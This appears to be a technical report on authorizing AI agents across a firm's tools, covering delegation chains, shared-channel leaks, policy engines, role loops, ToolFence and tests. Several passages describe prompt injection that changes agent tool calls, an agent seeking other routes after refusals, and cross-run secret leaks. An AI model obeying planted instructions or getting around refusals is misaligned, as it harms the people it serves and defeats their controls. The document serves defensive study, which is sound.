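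Strict intersection would sometimes block legitimate work. Tallam argues that it rules out confused deputies, but Hardy's compiler needed to write its statistics file, which its customers had no right to access. Intersecting the compiler's authority with the customer's for every action would have protected the billing file but also stopped the compiler from recording statistics. A modern equivalent is a tool that gives Ines the average discount across all customers without letting her read their contracts. Intersection should therefore apply to what a server does for the user, and the server should use its own authority only for a fixed, narrow purpose. The firm could create a permission to request the average and give it to Ines. The server could then read the contracts with its own account but return only the average.

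### Proposals for verifiable delegation

The last service in a chain needs proof of who delegated what before it can trust the chain. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a token to which each agent adds a signed block. In one example, a person's system allows searching and email with a $5 budget. The first agent passes on only searching, with a $1 budget. The next agent can narrow this further but can't restore email, because a verifier would reject the token. Agents can delegate this way without a central server.

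The overhead is small. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and the protocol took up 0.086% of the total time in a test with a real language model. Verifiers rejected all 100 attempts to add a permission that an earlier block had removed.

AIP's basic scopes are tool names, so a valid token proves only that the list of names got shorter, not that the next server gives a name such as `search` the same meaning. AIP's more advanced policies can add conditions, but somebody still has to write them in terms the verifier can interpret. The word "budget" can also mislead, because it refers to a ceiling written in the token. Verifiers don't add up what the agent has spent, so a separate program has to enforce the total.

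Tallam's composite principals also use a chain of signatures, but each delegation lists capabilities with their resources and limits, so they can represent the launch-plan example directly. The check uses the rights each participant had at the time of delegation, so if Ines stops looking after Northwind ten minutes later, the chain remains valid until the capability expires. Tallam gives structural arguments for the design but no formal proof.

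Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, start from influence instead of delegation. In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using a report that Ben wrote. Ben delegated nothing, but his report determines what the agent writes. Conflux allows the update only if both Ava and Ben may make it, according to the organisation's current permissions. If *D* is the set of everyone whose information influenced action *a*, and *P*(*u*, *a*) means that person *u* may perform it, the rule is

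allow *a* only if *P*(*u*, *a*) holds for every *u* in *D*

This check has to take place outside the model because, as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue, an authorised colleague and an outsider can write documents with exactly the same words. A deterministic check based only on the words must treat both documents alike, so it will make the wrong decision about one of them. The system has to record the author separately.

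They prove that Conflux prevents anyone from gaining authority through an agent, but only under strong assumptions. Every action must pass through the check, and the system must follow the rule correctly and check again when the action runs that neither the action nor the permissions have changed. The records must also identify everyone who influenced the action. If Ava pastes an outsider's text into a new document and the system lists only her as the author, *D* omits the outsider.

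The rule can also be inconveniently strict. Northwind might email its new address to Ines, who forwards it to the assistant. Northwind has no right to edit the firm's database, so Conflux would refuse the update even though Ines wants it. The firm would need a way for Ines to vouch for the address. An agent that reads two people's documents before doing anything may also end up with the rights of neither. Finishing the first person's task before opening the second document might avoid this.

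| | AIP | Composite principals | Conflux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rights count | everyone who delegated | everyone who delegated | everyone whose information influenced the action |
| What it compares | tool names, with optional conditions | operations on resources, with limits | permission for the proposed action |
| Effect of withdrawing a right | usually at expiry | at expiry | at the next check |
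| Main assumption | verifiers are honest and check every block | every step has a valid signature and accurate capabilities | complete records of influence |
| Evidence | working code, tested on one machine | a structural argument and tests of the core program | a conditional proof and tests on finite models |

Conflux's proof doesn't cover delegation, and the current system doesn't enable it at runtime. A firm that wants agents to pass authority to one another would therefore have to combine Conflux's rule with something like the other two designs.

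All three also need the systems to agree on what an action is. Signatures can prove that Ines delegated `manage`, and an influence record can prove that only she was involved, but neither shows whether `manage` includes deletion, so the firm's mapping has to specify that. For a short chain inside one firm, token exchange with a well-configured authorization server is probably enough. Signed chains become more useful when agents belong to different organisations that don't share an authorization server.

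### Shared channels and the two meanings of "audience"

Even a perfect chain establishes only what the assistant may read for Ines, not who may read its answer. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, retells a scenario from an OpenID Foundation white paper. A finance chief uses her own credentials to connect an agent to a Slack channel. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, and the agent finds the executive salary schedule among the files that the finance chief may open. It posts its answer in the channel, revealing the chief executive's salary to everyone there.

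Using the analyst's permissions as well would have prevented this, since the analyst couldn't open the schedule. But if the finance chief had asked the question herself, every participant in the chain would have had the right to read the file, and the analyst would still have seen the answer.

The word "audience" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In OAuth, it means the service named in a token's `aud` field, while in a shared channel it means the people who will read the reply. An engineer who reports that "the system checks the audience" may mean only that the token went to the right server.

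Kolhe proposes finding out who can read the channel before the agent retrieves anything, and limiting retrieval to what all of them may see. Here is how that might work in the firm's Northwind channel:

| Reader | Orders | Delivery address | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | yes | yes |
| Tomas | yes | yes | no |
| Guest from another supplier | yes | no | no |

If Ines asks for a summary of the account, the assistant can post the orders in the channel and send her the address and discount privately. The public reply shouldn't mention leaving out a discount, because that would reveal that one exists. To look up these rights, the assistant also needs a reliable link between each chat account and an account in the customer database.

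Limiting retrieval is safer than removing secrets from a finished answer, because the model can't repeat what it never received. But limiting retrieval doesn't help if the assistant still remembers the discount from a private conversation with Ines. Each conversation therefore needs its own memory, or the assistant must apply the same check to what it remembers.

Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, and there is little evidence of how often this happens. The article presents four security flaws from 2025 as examples, but none involved a colleague reading an answer in an ordinary channel. In three, data went to an outside attacker, and in the fourth, ServiceNow misidentified who was asking. But this can happen without an attacker or a software fault, so a firm can check for it by asking its own assistant a question in a test channel.

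The intersection also gets smaller as channels grow. In a channel with 500 members, the assistant may be able to use little beyond what the whole firm can read. Someone who joins later can usually scroll back to an answer that was safe to post at the time but contains information they aren't allowed to see. For anything sensitive, the assistant can post a link to the record instead, so the customer database checks each reader's rights when they open it.

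## Writing a policy that holds across all the tools

The firm can now link accounts, choose grants and pass Ines's identity along a chain, but its policy still exists only as an English sentence: "The assistant may read and change only the records of customers assigned to the person asking, and may delete nothing in production." Someone has to turn this into rules that four tools can enforce, and the tools' terms rarely match exactly what the policy's author meant.

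### The safe direction of an inexact translation

Let *Y* be the set of actions that the author meant to allow and *N* the set they meant to forbid. In a given tool, *A* is everything the allow rules cover and *D* is everything the deny rules cover. If a deny rule overrides an allow rule, the tool permits whatever is in *A* but not in *D*. A policy gap is an action in *N* that the tool permits. Either of these conditions rules out every gap:

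- *A* ⊆ *Y*. The allow rules cover only what the author meant to allow, and perhaps less.
- *N* ⊆ *D*. The deny rules cover everything the author meant to forbid, and perhaps more.

An allow rule should therefore err on the side of covering too little, and a deny rule on the side of covering too much. The firm should aim for both conditions, because a colleague may later add a broad allow rule without knowing about this policy. Here is what happens when each kind of rule errs in each direction:

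| | Covers too little | Covers too much |
|---|---|---|
| Allow rule for "assigned" customers | Ines can't open Halden Foods, and complains | Ines can also open two sister companies in the same account (policy gap) |
| Deny rule for "production" disks | the assistant destroys the unlabelled disk `halden-old` (policy gap) | the assistant can't remove an unlabelled test disk |

An exception has the opposite effect of the rule it belongs to. Suppose the firm forbids the assistant to destroy any disk unless its label is `env=test`. The exception permits destruction, so the label must cover only real test disks. In "account managers may edit records except for locked fields", the exception forbids edits, so the term for locked fields must cover all of them.

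How a rule applies to a tool depends on how the tool's term relates to the policy's term, for example whether it is broader or overlapping. If the terms only overlap, an allow rule can use only the common part, while a deny rule needs additional terms until together they cover the policy's term completely. If the tool has no counterpart for the policy's term, an allow rule grants nothing and a deny rule has to block the whole operation.

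Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) had to make this choice for conditions in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. They translated written requirements into rules for the Policy Machine, NIST's reference program for one access-control standard. The Policy Machine can't check a condition such as "before registration closes", and leaving out the conditions would have granted too much access in 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%). Their stricter version withholds those 98 permissions and lists them for the application to check. It also applies conditional prohibitions all the time, and both changes can only reduce access.

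### The firm's rules for its four tools

The firm can avoid translating "assigned" four times by looking it up only in the customer database. A program then sends the other tools information on which folders and channels belong to each customer and which employee looks after that customer.

| Tool | What the assistant may do | What it may never do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | read and edit rows whose "owner" field contains the asker's linked account, if the account covers a single company | delete a row, mark it as inactive or empty a table |
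| Document store | read and edit files in the folders listed for the asker's customers | move a file to the bin or empty the bin |
| Chat service | read and post in the channels listed for the asker's customers | hide or delete a message |
| Cloud host | nothing under this policy, because the host keeps no customer records | destroy anything unless its label is `env=test` |

Neither the document store nor the chat service has a term that matches "production", but the business depends on both every day, so the rules for both block all deletion. This also blocks the harmless part of the request to "clear out the old copies", so the firm might add an exception for temporary files that the assistant created during the same task.

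The copied lists can go out of date, so each one should have an expiry time, after which it grants nothing until the program refreshes it.

### How policy engines differ

A rule's effect also depends on the policy engine, the program that evaluates rules and returns a decision. Engines differ in what they do when no rule applies, when two rules conflict and when a request lacks information that a rule needs.

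Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, refuses a request unless a rule permits it, and one rule that forbids the request overrides any that permit it. XACML, an older standard, lets the policy's author choose how to handle these cases. One of its options, according to Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm*, is "permit unless deny", which permits the request in every undecided case, including when no rule applied or the evaluation failed.

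Suppose the firm's document store has these rules, in this order:

1. Allow the assistant to edit the Northwind folder.
2. Deny it edits to the Contracts subfolder.
3. Allow it to edit the file `renewal.docx` in that subfolder.

The way an engine resolves conflicts determines the result:

| File in Contracts | Deny wins | First match wins | Most specific rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| `renewal.docx` | refuse | allow | allow |
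| `prices.xlsx` | refuse | allow | refuse |

With "first match wins", the deny rule has no effect, and an engineer could fix this by moving it to the top. But the same engineer might then wrongly assume that order matters in Cedar. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list four standard methods in XACML, including "permit overrides", and point out that the standard defines them in English prose, which readers can misinterpret. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes an engine in which the winner depends on a priority setting, so two installations with identical rules can give different answers.

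Missing information is the most likely of these differences to catch the firm out, because nobody had labelled `halden-old`. Suppose another rule lets the assistant tidy up old disks, and an engineer writes this exception in Cedar:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"destroyDisk", resource)
unless { resource.env == "test" };
```

The disk has no `env` label, so the comparison causes an error. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, which leaves only the rule that allows tidying up, so the disk is deleted. An equivalent rule for AWS, Amazon's cloud host, would deny the request if the label is not "test". AWS treats this negative comparison as true when the label is missing, so it refuses to delete the disk.

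But AWS isn't always the safer of the two. If the firm instead writes a rule that *allows* destruction when the label is not "prod", and has no other rule that applies, the results are the other way round:

| Rule, for a disk with no label | Cedar | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Deny unless the label is "test" (another rule allows tidying up) | destroys the disk | refuses |
| Allow if the label is not "prod" | refuses | destroys the disk |

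Copying either rule word for word from one engine to the other would therefore reverse its effect on unlabelled disks. A simple rule that denies destruction if the label is "prod" would fail in both engines.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) illustrates the problem using a rule that forbids connections to an administrator's endpoint unless they come through a special network. For other connections, the application left out the network field instead of setting it to false, so Cedar skipped the rule and allowed the connection. Cedar reported an error alongside its decision, but an application that reads only the decision would miss the error. Skipping is still the only behaviour available in Cedar 4.11.0.

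The rule can check that the field exists before comparing it, as in `resource has env && resource.env == "test"`. If the firm also writes a schema that lists the field as optional, Cedar's validator warns about rules that lack this check. The application can also treat any "allow" that comes with an error as a refusal. For AWS policies, *IAM JSON policy elements* warns that a condition with the qualifier `ForAllValues` is true when the field is missing, and recommends a separate check that the field exists.

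A field can also be present but mean something else. In another One Cloud Please example, a rule lets people redeem a ticket if `resource.active` is true. Alice's ticket is inactive, but her user record also has an `active` field, which is set to true. If the application lets her specify any record as the ticket, she can specify her user record and the rule will accept it. A rule should check a record's type before reading its fields.

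### Role mappings that form a loop

Even if each tool's rules are right, a connection between tools can create access that neither tool allowed before. Researchers studied this in the 1990s, when organisations were linking separately managed databases. Gong and Qian, in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, presented in 1994, proposed two principles:

- **Autonomy:** anything that a system permitted by itself, it must still permit after the connection.
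- **Security:** anything that a system refused by itself, it must still refuse after the connection.

New access between the systems is acceptable unless somebody explicitly forbids it.

In their example, a corporation buys a research organisation. Alice, a supervisor there, can read Bob's files, but Bob can't read hers. At the corporation, Diana is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and can read his files. Letting Charles read Alice's files seems natural, but if somebody also lets Bob read Diana's, Bob can reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles.

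Roles can form the same kind of chain. Suppose the firm (A) buys a bookkeeping company (B). The firm's employees need to look over B's books, so an administrator gives them the role of auditor there. In B, auditors have all the rights of clerks, because they have to open whatever clerks open. B's clerks file confidential invoices in the firm's system, so another administrator treats them as managers in A. If an arrow means "gets the rights of", the result is

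employee in A → auditor in B → clerk in B → manager in A

Every employee of A can now act as a manager in A by going through B, although each administrator had a sensible reason for their mapping. A person might never try this route, but an agent that looks for another way after each refusal could find it within minutes.

A program can detect the loop by following the arrows. It lists every role that each role can reach within its own system, then adds the mappings and lists the reachable roles again. If an employee of A can now reach "manager in A" and couldn't before, the connection violates the security principle. Gong and Qian show that the number of steps grows at most with the cube of the number of entities. A firm with 12 tools and six roles in each has 72 entities, so the check takes about 373,000 steps (72³), or a fraction of a second.

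Repairing the connection is harder. Autonomy rules out taking clerks' rights away from B's auditors, so the firm has to change one of its two mappings. It could replace "manager in A" with a new role that can only file invoices. With many mappings, though, finding the largest secure set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. Unless such a method exists, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of mappings of the best one. Gong and Qian (1996), in *Computational issues in secure interoperation*, add that in a fully general setting the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case.

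These results are less serious for one firm than they sound, because 20 mappings have only about a million combinations and a computer can try them all. A larger organisation can add mappings one at a time and keep each one that passes the check. The final set is secure, but one early mapping may exclude two that would have been more useful, so it makes sense to add the most important mappings first.

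The network's security also depends on how the systems are connected. If every system connects only to a central one, or the connections form a tree, the whole network is secure whenever each connected pair is. A ring can be insecure even when every connected pair is secure. This favors connecting tools through one hub, such as the staff directory. A hub wouldn't have prevented the loop above, which involves only two systems, so each check has to include the mappings in both directions. The assistant can also copy data from one tool into another, which creates a link that no administrator recorded.

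If A checked who made the original request and allowed only what everyone in the chain has the right to do, that would stop the employee too. But this works only if B passes the employee's identity back to A.

### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

Gong and Qian's check covers who can reach what. A policy may also limit how much an agent discloses or what it uses information for, and an agent can break such a limit through a series of steps that are each permitted. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) call this a compositional authorization failure. They define it as one or more agent runs in which every action passes its own check but the actions together violate the overall policy.

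In the simpler kind, one run goes too far. Ines lets the assistant tell a supplier when she is free on Tuesday afternoon. Each answer about a single hour looks harmless, but after enough questions the supplier has her whole calendar. Pandey and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-30B, a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure, and ran it 60 times under each of three conditions:

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the limit |
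|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the task's purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Keeps a running total of what the agent has disclosed | 0 of 60 |

The running total blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so the 37% failure rate is weak evidence about agents in general. The comparison between the guards is more useful because it shows that a stricter check of individual actions can miss the problem almost entirely.

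The harder kind is visible only when someone compares two runs. An assistant may share *when* a person is free but not *why* they are busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same slot is a confidential interview and it offers slot 11. Both offers are fine by themselves, but the difference between them depends on the secret. Pandey and colleagues' rule for purpose is, roughly, that for any two runs *r* and *s*:

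if task(*r*) = task(*s*) and permitted view(*r*) = permitted view(*s*), then disclosure(*r*) = disclosure(*s*)

Here the permitted view is the list of free and busy slots. The rule compares what different runs disclose, so a single run can't violate it on its own. A guard that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any violation, however capable it is.

They also showed the example to nine language models acting as judges, in ten scenarios with three repetitions each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked it, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked it in 3 of 30 repetitions. Kimi-K2.6 also blocked 1 of 30 harmless controls, so its blocks were probably due to general caution. All nine models blocked an obvious violation every time. When the models saw both runs side by side, eight detected the problem in all 30 repetitions, and Llama-4-Maverick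 detected it in 17.

The models were bound to fail this test, because a judge that sees only one run lacks the information it needs. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present the results as nine separate weaknesses. They also classified six existing guards by their published designs, without running them, and none compares runs. The test doesn't measure how often agents leak secrets like this in practice. In 80 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, which suggests a rate of at most 3.7% on that task. An early analysis had reported a leak, but only because its program counted irrelevant wording.

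Comparing runs also has practical problems. Somebody has to define which differences in disclosure matter, and a harmless tie-break between two free slots looks the same as a leak. The firm can more easily prevent leaks by having the calendar tool give the assistant only free and busy times, so that the reasons someone is busy can't influence its answer.

Running totals need to be kept where all the calls are visible, either in the host or in a gateway in front of all four tools. The document store can count the files it sends, but not the records the customer database sends for the same task. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents, so the firm will probably have to build its own limits.

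### Effect labels and ToolFence

A gateway also needs to recognise deletion under all its names. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a guard that relies on a manifest, a list of tools that the host's operator has reviewed. The manifest gives each tool an effect label, such as "read", "communication", "financial", "external write" or "delete", and marks the arguments that determine whom or what a call affects. Unlike MCP's hints, these labels come from the operator's review, so a dishonest tool description can't change them.

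For Ines's request to change Northwind's address to 3 Mill Lane, ToolFence would work roughly like this:

1. A language model that sees only her request and the manifest writes a list of permitted calls. It might contain one call to `update_record`, with the address taken from her message and the record number taken from a search of the customer database.
2. The agent proposes a call.
3. An ordinary program compares the tool, the effect, the arguments and the number of uses with the list. If a planted instruction in an email has changed the address, the program refuses the call.
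4. If the task needs a call that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether to add it, and the program then checks the call again.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. On AgentDojo, a standard test, attacks on the model Qwen3-max succeeded 21.2% of the time without a defence and never with ToolFence. Much of the protection came from the check on arguments. On another test, removing that check raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

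Attacks that unfold over many steps succeeded more often, 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3. An attacker can make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model may approve it. In another experiment, ToolFence accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised proposals. All five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord", and checking where a value came from can't help when the user has been deceived.

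These tests measured attacks, not policy gaps, but the labels suit the firm's problem well. If the manifest gives the label "delete" to moving a file to the bin, marking a row as inactive and destroying a disk, the firm can write one deny rule for all of them. A tool that might delete something, such as `execute_sql`, should also have the label, because applying it unnecessarily is safer than missing a deletion. The firm has to write the deny rule itself because, as in the design by Sharma and colleagues, the list of permitted calls comes from the user's request.

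### Translating written policies with language models

An engineer can write the rules by hand for one sentence of policy and four tools. An organisation with hundreds of pages of policy will want a model to write most of them, and the evidence suggests that models do this much better in stages than from a single prompt.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, translated 372 statements into Rego, the language of the widely used engine Open Policy Agent. With one prompt, Claude produced a working rule for 15.3% of them. The figure was 50.3% when a program had Claude first extract the decision, person, action, resource, condition and purpose, then checked the rule and returned any errors to Claude.

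Most of that difference comes from statements for which the single prompt produced no rule. On the 77 statements that both methods translated, the single prompt was right 74.0% of the time and the staged method 90.9%. A rule counted as right if it passed automatic tests, but the tests came from the same extracted parts as the rule, so a misreading at the start could still pass.

The single prompt's mistakes often widened access. It left out the active deny rule in five of eight prohibitions and the ownership condition in three of five statements such as "their own records". Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also warn that models turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. The same mistake in the firm's policy would give every account manager access to every customer.

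Habib and colleagues report the better results. In their system, the model only fills in a fixed template for each sentence, and an ordinary program builds the rules from it. The rules matched the meaning of 95.7% of 714 sentences from public requirements documents. The system then writes each rule back as an English sentence and asks a model whether the original sentence supports it. This check flagged 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 whose rules had errors. If the reviewer corrected all 26, about 99.3% of the sentences would have correct rules.

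The remaining errors can make a safety policy too permissive. Four of the 31 errors were dropped conditions, and the check missed three of them. A rule without its condition still resembles the original sentence, but it allows more. A reviewer should therefore search the original text for words such as "only", "unless", "assigned" and "after", and confirm that each has a counterpart in the rule.

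Neither study covers the firm's main difficulty, because each translated sentences into a single set of terms. A model could translate "delete" perfectly for the customer database, but it would need the inventory to determine that deletion on the cloud host is irreversible.

### The cost of refusing too much

Every rule that errs on the side of caution blocks some legitimate work. Habib and colleagues' stricter version refused 23 of 390 test requests that the looser one had granted, and some of the 23 would have been acceptable once the application had checked the condition.

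A defence's design greatly affects how many tasks the agent completes and how long it takes. In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-max, the agent completed 66.3% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a defence, 64.3% with ToolFence, and 43.1% with CaMeL, an earlier system that strictly separates planning from untrusted data. Both defences stopped every attack in that test, so CaMeL's extra refusals did not prevent any more attacks. The agent took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as it did without a defence, and almost 13 times as long with CaMeL.

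Much of ToolFence's advantage seems to come from adding missing permissions during a task. On another test, an agent under attack completed 35.8% of its tasks when ToolFence lacked this step, fewer than the 40.1% it completed with no defence. A fixed list of rules can therefore disrupt everyday work more than the attacks it prevents, although each successful attack may do far more harm.

A rough calculation can show whether a rule is worth having. Suppose the ban on destroying unlabelled disks causes five needless refusals a day, and each takes an engineer two minutes, or 10 minutes a day in total. If a wrong deletion causes 2,000 minutes of extra work, the ban is worth having as long as it prevents at least one every 200 working days. A rule that caused the same number of needless refusals over address changes, where a mistake takes two minutes to fix, would be worth having only if it prevented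 at least five mistakes a day. The firm should accept many needless refusals for deletion and disclosure, but few for ordinary edits.

A refusal also affects what an agent does next. A strict rule in one tool can push the agent towards less protected routes, such as the stray token at PocketOS, unless the firm has closed them too. The refusal should name the rule and the person who can grant an exception, so that the agent can ask that person instead of trying another route. It should not suggest a broader permission, which some servers do when they name a missing scope.

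The rules should also apply to the assistant, not to Ines's own account. If the firm restrained the assistant by taking away her right to delete a file, it would break Gong and Qian's autonomy principle, and she would probably ask for a broad permission to get her work done.

Refusals also help the firm find labels that need correcting. If most of the cloud host's refusals concern 30 unlabelled test disks, an engineer can check them and label them `env=test`. Those refusals then stop, and the rule still protects every other disk.

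## Testing the connected tools and catching later changes

So far the firm has mostly checked its rules by reading them. To find out what the connected tools actually do, someone has to send requests through the assistant and see what changes in each system. The most useful requests are ones whose results depend on how a tool interprets a term, because a misinterpretation then has a visible effect.

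### A test plan

The firm should run these tests on spare records and disks that have the same kinds of accounts, labels and sharing settings as the real ones.

| Test | How to run it | Correct result | Mismatch that a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request from two people | Ines changes a test customer assigned to her, then Tomas asks for the same change | Ines succeeds, Tomas doesn't | a tool takes "the person asking" to be the server's account, or reuses Ines's authorization |
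| Two customers with one name | ask the assistant to send a document to one of them, giving only the name | it asks which one | something treats a name as an identifier |
| Dashboard and API | delete a spare disk through each, then try to restore both | the undo periods match the inventory | "delete" differs between the two interfaces |
| One hop further | have the assistant pass Ines's request to another agent, and include one action she isn't allowed | the same answer as without the extra agent | a service loses her identity or reads a permission more broadly |
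| After access ends | take the test customer away from Ines, then repeat her request at once, after ten minutes and after her token expires | refusal within the delay in the inventory | "assigned" means "assigned when the list was copied" or "when the token was issued" |

Ines has to go before Tomas. If he goes first, a server that reuses stored authorizations won't have one from Ines yet, so it will refuse him and appear to work correctly. The dashboard test takes a few minutes, and it would have shown PocketOS that only the dashboard offered an undo.

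Each test also needs a matching request that should succeed, to catch an assistant that refuses too much. For example, if Ines names the city as well as the customer, the assistant should act without asking a question. The tester should check the record itself instead of relying on the assistant's report. A request that times out counts as neither a pass nor a failure.

### What a clean result shows

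If the assistant fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the assistant makes 200 changes a day, a 1% bound from 300 clean tests still allows two wrong changes every day. If the firm divides the 300 tests equally among the five kinds, each kind gets only 60, and the bound for each rises to about 5%. The tests also give no information about disks without labels unless at least one test included such a disk.

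The tests also have to be independent. Sending one request 300 times with the same records mostly shows that the result repeats. For a fixed permission check, one run per case is nearly enough, and the firm should put its effort into testing different people, records and settings. Repetition is more useful for testing the model's choices, which can vary from run to run. If a test fails and an engineer fixes the cause, the count should start again, because the earlier passes came from a different system.

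*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) illustrates how to interpret a count of zero. Kraishan scanned code from 14,353 public MCP servers and found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model, which gives an upper bound of 0.027% of servers. (The rule above gives 0.021%; Kraishan used a slightly more cautious formula.) The scanner searched for known patterns, so the bound applies only to instructions that nobody had tried to disguise.

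### Logs that an engineer can join

After a failed test, an engineer has to find the entries in several logs that belong to the same request. The change to Northwind's address might leave these:

| Log | Trace number | Who | What | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's host | 7f3a | chat user 80317 | `update_record`, N-204 | sent |
| MCP server | 7f3a | `ividal2`, through `firm-assistant` | edit N-204 | allowed |
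| Customer database | none | `customer-mcp-server` | update row 88121 | done |

The engineer can match the first two entries by their trace number, but can match the database's entry only by its time, which fails if the server edited two customers in the same second. The server should pass the trace number to the database. If the database has nowhere to store it, the server can record the database's transaction number next to the trace number in its own log.

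Each entry should contain:

- the trace number, and a separate number for each attempt, so that nobody mistakes a retry for the original
- the person and the agent, with the system that issued each identifier
- the operation, and the permanent identifier of the resource that the tool acted on
- the decision and the reason for it
- the time, with its time zone
- the versions of the policy and the tool definition in force

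Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, writes that if a server refuses a call before identifying the caller, the log entry must record the caller as unknown rather than use a placeholder name. Access tokens and protected content should stay out of the logs.

Many systems keep detailed records only of refusals. That isn't enough here, because in a policy gap every tool allows the action.

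### A benchmark of execution checks

Liu focuses mainly on how to check a call at the moment it runs. A call may go ahead only if an active grant matches its principal, capability (the operation the tool offers), scopes and resource. The system must work out which resource the call would affect without relying on the caller's claim. It can also require a person's approval, but that approval can't replace a missing grant.

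This rule accounts for several of the eight properties in Liu's benchmark. The others cover transfers of data, single-use approvals and logs. Liu ran 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks against five configurations:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No execution checks | 18 | 25 |
| Ownership check, text scans and approval prompts, with every prompt approved | 11 | 24 |
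| The same, with high-risk prompts declined | 3 | 14 |
| All eight properties, in one central program | 0 | 25 |
| All eight properties, split between a gateway and a server | 0 | 25 |

Only one legitimate task failed in the second configuration, and the cause was a mismatch in meaning. A user had permission to read a colleague's note, but the server treated "may read" as "owns".

Liu then removed 16 checks from the central program, one at a time. Without the grant check, six attacks succeeded. Removing any of seven other checks let no attack through, but for six of them, an additional test aimed at that check revealed the loss. The seventh was the logging, which doesn't block anything. The firm can use this method by switching off one rule at a time in a test copy. If every test still passes, the plan has no test for that rule.

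The perfect scores are weak evidence about real attacks, since Liu wrote the cases around the properties and built both systems that have them. Trials with live models rarely challenged the checks. In one, three models made no attempt at the attacker's goal in 209 usable sessions, even with no checks in place. Liu's upper bound of 1.8% is therefore for how often those models attempt those attacks, not how often the checks fail. In another trial, a DeepSeek model attempted some attacks, and the two systems blocked all ten harmful calls. The checks also lowered agents' success on tasks without an attack, from 68 of 69 sessions to 60 of 68 and 59 of 67 with the two systems.

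The most important limit for a firm worried about inconsistent meanings is that Liu assumes the program connecting each tool accurately declares which permissions a call needs, what the call does and which resource it affects. If that program's developer wrongly believes that a deletion is reversible, the call can pass every check. The benchmark therefore tests whether a system enforces its rules, but the firm still needs its own tests to check whether those rules mean what it thinks they mean.

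### Tool descriptions that don't match the code

Developers often get such declarations wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. They found a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description.

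The most common problem, in 35.4% of the mismatches, was that the description included features the code lacked. A missing feature may only waste time, but some of these were safeguards. According to its description, one tool asked the user for approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order directly. Another tool was described as running database queries "safely" but ran any query it received. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the tool had an undeclared side effect. For instance, a converter for "local" PDF files uploaded each file to an outside service.

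A language model made these judgements. It had to check each tool once for consistency and once for inconsistency, then settle any disagreement. People reviewed 200 tools that the model had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches. The model had passed about 15,100 tools in total, so at the same rate it would have missed around 380 mismatches. Including these would raise the share of mismatched tools from 11% to about 13% of those that had a description to check.

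Eight percent of the servers had 60% of the mismatches, so if the firm finds one wrong description on a server, it should check that server's other tools closely. It can run each tool in an isolated environment with made-up data and record which files the tool changes and which addresses it contacts. This would reveal the PDF upload even if the firm couldn't read the code.

### Tool definitions that change after approval

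A tool can change after it passes every test. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the version histories of 515 MCP servers in *MCPEvol-Bench* and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

Kraishan examined the public MCP registry's records of such changes. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had made at least one change without changing any identifier. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's address moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these were probably routine moves, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a routine move from a takeover, and a firm that already uses the server can't tell them apart either. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so it can't show whether those changed.

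This undermines consent because if Ines once clicked "Always allow" for a tool, her approval may still apply after the tool's maker rewrites it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems published in March, clients did not alert users when a definition changed. Since July, according to Model Context Protocol, a server's list of tools has carried a time limit and a note on whether a host may share the list between users. A host can use the time limit to decide when to fetch the list again, but it still has to check whether anyone has approved the new version.

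The firm can detect changes itself by storing a hash of each tool's name, description, schema and annotations. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if any character does. The host can compare hashes whenever it fetches the tool list, and suspend a tool's approvals if its hash has changed. Kraishan also recommends fixing the version and host in advance and asking for consent again if the host changes.

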